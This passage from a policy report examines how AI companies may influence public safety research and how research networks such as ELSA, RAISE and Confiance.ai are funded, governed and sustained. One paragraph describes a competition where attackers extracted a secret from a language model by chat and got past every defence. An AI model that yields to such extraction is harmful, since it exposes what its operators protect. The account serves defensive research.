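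For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to find out why the field does so little research with human participants. Five interviewees also raised concerns about industry. Two of them, including the only interviewee who worked in industry, worried about the influence of commercially motivated companies. The other three doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. A manager at a non-profit pointed out that companies have an incentive to make their models look extremely robust.

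These interviews are weak evidence of influence. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference and their own contacts, and interviewees' worries do not show that companies have changed any findings. The interviews also suggest that supervisors and budgets can narrow research agendas towards technical topics without any help from companies. Several researchers had supervisors who discouraged work with human participants, and one could not run such a study because it would have cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000.

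Bo and colleagues also draw on Strauss and colleagues' finding that company papers receive more citations than university papers. If that is right, companies may shape what others study by getting more attention, and rules about committee seats would not change this.

| Channel | What happened in other industries | What is known about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tobacco lawyers paid for work outside the normal review | Many professors have taken company money; an effect on findings is only suspected |
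| Seats | Eight of nine public advisers also sat on the sugar industry's panel | Companies advise the EU and belong to the NIST consortium; their effect on decisions is unclear |
| Data and models | Drug companies decided what to contribute | Labs decide who can study their unreleased models |
| Future jobs | The sugar and tobacco cases offer little evidence | Most new AI PhDs join companies; an effect on public research is only suspected |
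| Choice of questions | The sugar industry's report supplied 40 percent of the priorities text in a public call | Companies publish little on harm after release; an effect on networks is only suspected |
| Delay of publication | The tobacco council's grant holders could generally publish | Some network contracts allow delays; evidence of misuse is lacking |

*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that the tobacco evidence is so detailed only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. The lack of similar evidence about AI labs is therefore only mildly reassuring.

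### Which safeguards close which channels

Networks can limit company influence in several ways. Each of them closes some channels and leaves others open:

| Safeguard | Money | Seats | Data and models | Future jobs | Choice of questions | Delay of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Money without votes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
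| Blind pooling | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Guaranteed publication | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside review | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Observer status lets companies take part without a vote. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed it for the network of national institutes in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Companies would join only the working groups that need their technical knowledge, such as one on standard methods for testing models, and would stay out of a group that sets the network's priorities. The network could also limit them to certain meetings or to formal consultations. To qualify, companies would at least have to keep the voluntary safety commitments they made at the White House and the Seoul summit.

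Observers can still have a lot of influence. The sugar industry had no official place on the institute's task force. Tobacco companies were also outsiders when the US Institute of Medicine invited them, as stakeholders, to share information for a report on reducing the harm from tobacco. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts*, they delivered carefully prepared messages and were satisfied with the report. Observer status works better if the network also publishes what observers submit, so that others can see which parts of it reached the final text.

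Another drawback of the entry condition is that it would shut out a lab that ignores its commitments, which may be the lab the network most needs to hear from. Adan and colleagues also advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, partly because companies prefer to deal with one institute at a time. They think companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results widely.

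A network can let a company pay into its fund without giving it a say over individual grants. This prevents the deadlock that EFPIA's half of the votes made possible, but the company can still threaten to stop paying, and managers who want a second round of funding have a reason to avoid upsetting it. The network can reduce this risk by collecting several years' money in advance, or by capping each company's share so that the network can survive without any one of them. Companies may give less on these terms, since they get less in return.

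Blind pooling puts sponsors' money into a common pot so that nobody can link a company to a particular grant, and grant holders have no particular sponsor to please. But there are so few frontier labs that everyone knows roughly who contributed. Blind pooling can also conflict with openness, because readers of a paper need to know who paid for it. One solution is to keep sponsors and applicants apart until the decisions are final, then publish each contributor's name and the amount it gave.

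Conflict-of-interest rules require people to declare their funding, shares and job offers, and to stay out of decisions that affect their sponsors. The University of Sydney team wants declarations to also cover a company's part in choosing the research question, which would have exposed the sugar industry's role. Rules could also require a public scientist to report talks about a job with a lab, and to stop working on that lab's models during those talks.

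Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude too many people. If half of the qualified experts have taken company money, a network that bans them all must choose from the other half, who may know less about current models. Tobacco control became stricter over time. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, governments at first worked with the industry on voluntary agreements, which the companies knew were ineffective and used to head off binding rules. Health researchers eventually gave up on partnership. This was relatively easy because they could study cigarettes without the companies' permission.

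Guaranteed publication gives researchers the right to publish after a fixed period, whatever a sponsor thinks of the results. It is the only safeguard here that fully stops sponsors from suppressing findings, which the others do little to prevent. But the tobacco council's researchers published thousands of papers and still served the industry's purpose, so a network needs other safeguards too. Some labs will also be less willing to lend sensitive material if they cannot block a paper about it.

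Outside review, as at the Health Effects Institute, is fairly cheap. If two reviewers spent two days on each of 60 projects at £1,000 a day, the total would be £240,000, less than 1 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million. But reviewers of finished studies assess only the work that was commissioned. They might have found every paper from the dental programme sound and never asked about the missing food test. A network therefore also needs outsiders to review its list of topics before it issues a call for proposals, ideally including people who study harms that its sponsors would rather not examine.

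No safeguard in the table gives researchers control over models, so a lab that finds a network's rules too strict can refuse to lend any. Excluding labs from decisions would do little harm to theory or to experiments on open-weight models, but a study like the one on the training of OpenAI's o3 would be impossible without the company's cooperation. A network could sensibly exclude companies from choosing topics and grants but still work closely with them on particular experiments, under contracts that guarantee publication.

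### Who chose the Alignment Project's grants?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21 percent of the Alignment Project's money, enough for about 12 average-sized grants. Other companies also back the fund, so the total corporate share is probably higher, but UK AISI gave a figure only for OpenAI when it announced the winners.

AISI published its list of topics before OpenAI became a backer, so OpenAI's money probably did not influence it. Anthropic was a backer from the start, but it is unclear whether the company commented on the topics.

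In its announcement, AISI did not name the expert reviewers and moderation board that assessed the full proposals, or say whether any of them worked for a funder. The effect of the funders' own scores also depends on a weighting that AISI has not explained. If, for illustration, each funder's score counted in proportion to the money it contributed, OpenAI could raise a proposal's overall score by about one point out of ten by giving it a 10 instead of a 5. With 101 teams competing for 60 grants, many proposals near the cut-off could easily be less than a point apart.

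It is also possible that OpenAI scored no proposals. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to tell applicants the result by 19 November 2025, and it announced OpenAI's contribution together with the winners. If OpenAI joined after the decisions, its money may only have let AISI fund more of the proposals that reviewers already liked. At the average grant size, the £15 million from the launch would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60.

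The known grants don't suggest that the labs have captured the programme, since several, such as LawZero's, have little commercial value for them. But a handful of grants isn't enough to rule out influence, because the effect of a funder's objections would show up among the 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing.

AISI could settle most of these doubts by publishing the reviewers' names and interests, and the number of grants that would have gone to other teams if the funders' scores had not counted. It could do both without identifying losing applicants. It could also do without OpenAI's contribution, which is less than 5 percent of the additional £120 million that the government announced for AISI in October 2026. Replacing OpenAI's models would be much harder. AISI needs them for its own tests, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if the company had never contributed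 to the fund.

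## Do the networks hold together and move fast enough?

Members can also weaken a network by losing interest in it. A university may join for the grant, send a junior researcher to the meetings and otherwise carry on as before. A company may stop taking part once it has learned what it wanted to know. The EU has funded Networks of Excellence since 2002, and its auditors have examined what became of the early ones.

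### Who can make a partner do anything?

The winners of an EU call sign a grant agreement with the Commission and a consortium agreement with each other. Many projects base the consortium agreement on DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), a template that European research organisations wrote together. Consortia can change the template, so ELSA's rules may differ from it.

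Under the template, a General Assembly makes the main decisions. It meets at least every six months, and each partner has one vote. Two thirds of the partners have to attend, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast. In a network of 26 partners, 18 would have to attend, and 12 of them could decide for everyone. Large projects can add an executive board to handle business between assemblies.

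Twelve partners can take a decision, but a single partner can veto it if it can show that the decision would severely affect its work, costs, intellectual property or other legitimate interests. Suppose the assembly wants to move €200,000 from a university that has produced little to one that has done well. The first university would have a good case for a veto, and the partners would then have to look for a solution that suits them all.

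The coordinator has limited power. It collects reports, passes on the EU's money and normally chairs the assembly, but it may not sign contracts for the other partners or expand its own role.

The assembly can expel a partner that seriously breaks the contract. It first votes that there has been a breach, and the partner then has 30 days to fix it. If the partner fails to, the assembly can vote to expel it. The partner cannot veto either decision. Each vote takes effect only after the partners have had 15 days to object to the minutes. With the notice periods for two meetings, the whole procedure takes between two and a half and three months. The other partners can claim damages, but the template caps these at once or twice the offender's share of the project's cost, unless the offender acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

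A network can expel a partner that delivers nothing, but not one that hands in its reports on time while keeping its best people on other work, because that is not a breach. The assembly cannot give those people orders either, since the universities employ them.

The Commission has more power because it controls the money. It sends independent experts to review each project and can reduce or end the grant. Some newer grants pay a fixed sum for each finished block of work, so a partner that fails can cost the others money. They can try to recover the loss from that partner, which gives everyone a reason to notice problems early.

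An optional clause in the template covers export controls. If export law stops a partner from doing its job, the partner is not in breach, but after six weeks the assembly can give the work to someone else. A European network that relied on an American model could use this clause if Washington cut off access, as it did for foreign users earlier in 2026. But the clause would help only if another partner had a model that could do the same job.

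### What the auditors found in 2009

The EU created Networks of Excellence for its sixth framework programme, which ran from 2002 to 2006. It paid €1.2 billion towards 167 networks with about 5,000 participants. The average network had about 30 partners and received €7 million. The Commission wanted the partners to merge their research programmes permanently and keep working together after the funding ended.

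The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its budget, examined the results in *‘Networks of Excellence’ and ‘Integrated Projects’ in Community research policy* (2009). The audit also covered Integrated Projects, another new type of grant, for research with fixed goals. The auditors analysed independent experts' reviews of 101 networks and 298 Integrated Projects, surveyed 387 research organisations and spoke with 60 researchers. They also visited coordinators and participants in 14 projects, eight of them Networks of Excellence.

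All the network coordinators surveyed, and 92 percent of the other participants, were satisfied with the quality of the collaboration. Companies found it less fruitful than universities did. The work was mostly decent, though it often fell short of what the partners had promised. Experts had rated every project "excellent" when the Commission chose it, but reviewers later rated 44 percent of the networks and Integrated Projects no better than "acceptable".

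The networks did much worse at their main task. The experts found that partners had fully reorganised and integrated their activities in 59 of the 101 networks. None of the networks the auditors examined could yet continue its joint research without public money.

These two results are fairly easy to reconcile. The experts wrote their reviews before the end of 2007, when many networks probably still had EU money, so they could see whether partners were working closely together but not whether they would continue. The auditors asked what would happen when the money ran out. In one information technology network, for example, the partners had built a shared web portal, which they called a "virtual centre of excellence", and several had started a joint school. When the grant ended, they applied for and received a second one. They told the auditors that they could not keep up the joint activities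 without EU funds.

The auditors found that most partners committed only a small part of their research capacity to a network. Partners also promised staff and equipment but refused to let a network's governing bodies decide how to use them, and in most cases the leading scientists did not take part.

The grants were small, which makes this less surprising. An average network's €7 million, divided among 30 partners over five years, comes to about €47,000 a year each, less than the cost of one experienced researcher in much of western Europe. A university would be foolish to give a committee of its competitors control of a department for that amount. Leading scientists also had more important work to do than attend meetings about a small share of their budget.

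The auditors blamed the design as well. Five years was too short for rival institutions to merge their programmes, and the Commission had cut the planned duration further for five of the eight networks the auditors visited. Companies worried about intellectual property. Many participants had also misunderstood the purpose of the grant, thinking it was simply for networking. Only 53 percent said they had definitely understood how a Network of Excellence differed from an Integrated Project when they applied.

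The auditors also warned that EU money may have replaced money that the universities would otherwise have spent. Under EU rules, partners were expected to pay part of the cost themselves. In 12 of the 14 projects examined, the auditors found public bodies that contributed 30 to 80 percent less than the EU reimbursed.

### The Commission's reply and later programmes

The Commission disagreed with the verdict on integration. It replied that several networks had become self-sustaining, that 59 out of 101 was "a considerable proportion", and that it might be too soon for a final judgement. It also said that networks in information technology and nanotechnology tended to last longer than those in other fields, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

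The auditors visited only eight of the 167 networks. If they had picked them at random, and half of all the networks could have survived without EU money, the chance of picking eight that could not would have been about 1 in 250. If a quarter could have survived, the chance would have been about 1 in 10. So a fair number of networks may have lasted, but it is very unlikely that a majority did. A group of experts working for the Commission had reached the same conclusion in 2008, finding that only a minority of networks were moving convincingly towards independence.

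The networks did not expect to survive without help. In 2007, 56 of them, representing more than 13,000 researchers, asked the Commission to secure the future of the most successful ones, according to *NoEs call for additional EU support to guarantee permanence* from CORDIS, the EU's information service on the research it funds. European Sources Online's *University networks look for longer life* reports that universities complained the EU had abandoned them after four or five years, before they could become independent. Their complaint supports the auditors' view that five years was too short, but it also shows that the networks wanted a longer grant more than a plan to do without one.

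In the next framework programme, which began in 2007, the average number of partners fell to just under 20. The EU stopped holding consortium members jointly responsible for each other's debts, a rule that had deterred companies, and set up a guarantee fund instead. Consortia also got more freedom to decide which existing knowledge their members had to share. The Commission let some older networks run longer without new money and planned to consider further funding case by case.

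The EU also relied less on these grants. Networks of Excellence and Integrated Projects received almost half the money in the sixth programme. In the seventh, networks and similar large projects had received 16 percent by February 2009. But the EU was still trying to make its older networks last in 2010, four years after the sixth programme ended, as shown by a call that CORDIS lists as *Strengthening the implementation of durable integration in FP6 Networks of Excellence*.

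### ELSA after four years

The EU later revived the Network of Excellence format for AI. By 2025 it was funding nine such networks, according to Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*. ELSA started in September 2022 with a three-year plan, and in 2025 the Commission extended it by twelve months, to 31 August 2026.

ELSA had also gained 14 members from the wider ELLIS network by August 2025, according to its periodic report to the Commission. That brings the total to about 40 if none of the 26 founders left. The growth is a sign of health, but it also makes ELSA larger than the average network in 2009, when the auditors warned that big consortia are hard to manage.

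By August 2025 the members had written more than 270 papers. This number is a poor measure of what the grant added, because the members were leading researchers who would have published a lot anyway, and a paper can acknowledge a grant that paid for only a small part of the work. Two papers that Angelov picks out as examples in *ELSA* give a better idea of the network's value.

In the first, Alaa Anani, Tobias Lorenz, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele (2025) address a weakness in a common way of explaining an image-recognition system's decisions, which is to highlight the pixels that mattered most. An engineer might use the highlighting to check that a car recognised a pedestrian by the person's shape and not by a nearby traffic light. But a change to the image too small for anyone to notice may move the highlighted area, even though the system's decision stays the same.

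Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute the explanation each time, and count how often each pixel is rated important. If the results for a pixel agree often enough, they can prove that no change to the image below a certain size would reverse its rating. This guarantees that the explanation is stable, but not that it is right or that the car will stop. Still, it is the sort of mathematical safety result that ELSA asked for in its agenda, and few companies have a strong commercial reason to work on it.

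The second paper reports on a 2024 competition that Edoardo Debenedetti, Javier Rando and colleagues organised. Teams gave a language model a secret and built defences to stop the model from revealing it. Other teams then tried to extract the secret by chatting with the model. Attackers got past every defence at least once, and the organisers published more than 137,000 of the conversations so that others could study the attacks.

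This result supports networks more strongly than the paper on explanations does, because a competition needs several groups to agree on the rules and take part. ELSA built a platform for such competitions and hosted 11 between March 2024 and August 2025. A lab can test its own defences, but it has less reason than a network to publish results showing that they all failed.

Some of the people involved have continued this line of work elsewhere. Debenedetti later led the 2025 paper on a protective layer for language models, with researchers at Google. Sahar Abdelnabi, another of the competition's organisers, is one of the ELLIS Institute researchers with an Alignment Project grant for work on test awareness. It is impossible to say how much of this they owe to ELSA, but a network can have lasting effects through its people even if the organisation disappears.

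ELSA also adapted to events better than its 2021 call might suggest, taking up subjects that had little or no place in the 2023 agenda. Its privacy researchers shifted much of their work to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and other members tested how language models hold up under attack. Members have also advised the EU's AI Office, taken part in a panel there on losing control of AI, and worked with the non-profit SaferAI on how much AI helps hackers.

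The network had mixed success in attracting companies. It gave twelve start-ups and small firms €60,000 each, along with advice from its researchers. This helps small firms, but a firm that receives a grant for one project has little reason to pay for the network later.

ELSA's members responded to the end of their grant much as their predecessors had, by seeking new funding. By the spring of 2026 they were part of a new EU project on foundation models called ELLIOT, were negotiating over a bid for training money, had another EU proposal under review, and were preparing an application to the German research ministry. Some of the researchers will therefore probably keep working together, but on different subjects and with new public money.

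ELLIS may be the part that lasts. Researchers founded it in 2018, before ELSA existed. Universities and institutes with their own budgets host its local units, so a unit does not close when one EU grant runs out. ELLIS has announced five new units, in the Côte d'Azur, Hamburg, Innsbruck, Ireland and Norway. It probably survives because it is much looser than the merged research programmes that the Commission had in mind in 2002.

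### A year to start a "European AI Institute"

The Commission's next attempt is RAISE, its virtual institute for AI in science. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). The pilot includes the €17 million grant for a network of leading AI laboratories, which the call describes as a distributed "European AI Institute".

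The EU call is for basic research at the frontier of AI and does not mention safety. The winners must draw up a five-year research agenda with targets and milestones, run joint projects, and jointly supervise PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. During the first year they must also invite more laboratories to work with them. The EU published the call on 16 December 2025 and accepted proposals from 15 January to 15 April 2026. Ideal-ist expects the winners to sign the grant agreement around 15 December 2026, a year after publication.

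Only four consortia applied. The Commission ruled out two on formal grounds, which left the experts with two proposals, both scoring below 13 out of 15. They recommended the one that scored at least 12.5 and put the other on a reserve list. Another topic in the same round drew 105 proposals and had a cut-off of 14.5. Competition may have been weak because only established institutes with their own buildings and many AI teams could apply, and Europe has few of them.

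The plan for RAISE resembles the networks that the auditors criticised. Separate institutions are again to pool resources in a virtual institute, and the call does not require them to keep paying for the joint work after the grant ends. The main difference is that a "substantial share" of the effort must go into research. That should prevent a repeat of networks that mostly organised workshops, but it does not determine who controls the staff.

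Other parts of RAISE have also been slow to take shape. In June 2026 the Commission was still looking for members of RAISE's academic advisory board, with a deadline in September (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). In October it announced pledges from Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others, who can contribute models, computing time, data or training (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). The Commission will review the pledges every year. Pledges are quick to arrange, but a company can let one lapse more easily than a contract.

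The EU has become faster since the first networks, though it is still slower than the British programme.

| Programme | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU research grants, 1999–2002 | Deadline to contract | 9 months on average |
| EU research grants, 2002–06 | Deadline to contract | 13 months on average |
| RAISE laboratory network, 2026 | Deadline to contract | 8 months expected |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Deadline to planned start of first projects | Just under 4 months |
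| AISI's study of its own testing accident, 2026 | Discovery to publication | Just under 3 months |

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 about three months later. At that rate, a lab would replace its leading model about four times between when the RAISE call is published and when the grant is signed. A consortium that designed its proposal around one model would start work when few people still used it.

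How much a delay matters depends on the research. The proof about stable explanations does not depend on any one model, and neither does most of the theory that the Alignment Project pays for, so a year's delay there is unfortunate but not serious. Delay is much worse for tests of what current models can do, or for investigating an accident like AISI's, where the researchers needed to examine the models while the companies were still running them. AISI could react within weeks because it already employed the scientists and had agreements with the labs. A call for proposals cannot be that fast, however well officials run it.

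A network that is already running can react faster than a new one, as ELSA's move to language models shows. The EU could therefore save a lot of time by giving an existing network money not yet assigned to particular tasks. But partners with vetoes would have to agree on how to spend it, and the early networks could not even get their members to share control of the staff they had promised.

Shorter procedures do not make a programme last, either. AISI awarded the Alignment Project's grants quickly but has almost entirely dropped the second round. The NIST consortium, which has no grants to award, was quiet for over a year while the government changed its purpose. Industry is no faster, judging by the Frontier Model Forum's slow second round of grants.

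### Why companies stayed in Confiance.ai

France tried a more industrial model. In 2021 its government started Confiance.ai, a programme on trustworthy AI with a budget of about €45 million over four years. The thirteen founding partners were four research institutes and nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. SystemX, a technology institute near Paris, coordinated them.

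The companies supplied the problems. Renault, for example, wanted software to check photographs of welds on a production line, and needed to know when to trust the results. Researchers and engineers used such cases to develop methods and tools for testing an AI system, estimating the uncertainty of its answers, and documenting the evidence that it works.

These companies needed the answers for their own business. Aviation authorities will not approve a neural network for a safety-critical job in an aircraft without good evidence that it behaves safely, and nobody had an established way to provide that evidence. A company gains little from keeping such a method secret, because an authority is more likely to accept a method that other companies also use. Airbus and Safran could therefore share this work with each other and with carmakers without giving away what makes their products sell.

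When the programme ended, its partners set up the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain its methods and tools and to bring in members from other countries. The auditors had looked for this kind of continuation in 2009 and not found it. But maintaining existing tools costs far less than a €45 million research programme, and it is too early to know whether the companies will pay for much new research without the government.

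Confiance.ai also dealt with fairly narrow systems, such as those that inspect parts or recognise objects on a road. Its companies were mostly customers of AI research. Frontier labs sell the technology and can usually release a model without anyone's approval, so they have less need for a shared method of proving that a model is safe.

The EU's AI Act may change this, because it requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the AI Office accepted a network's tests as good evidence that a lab had done so, the labs would have a reason to stay in the network after the grant ended. They would also have a much stronger reason to influence which tests the network chose.
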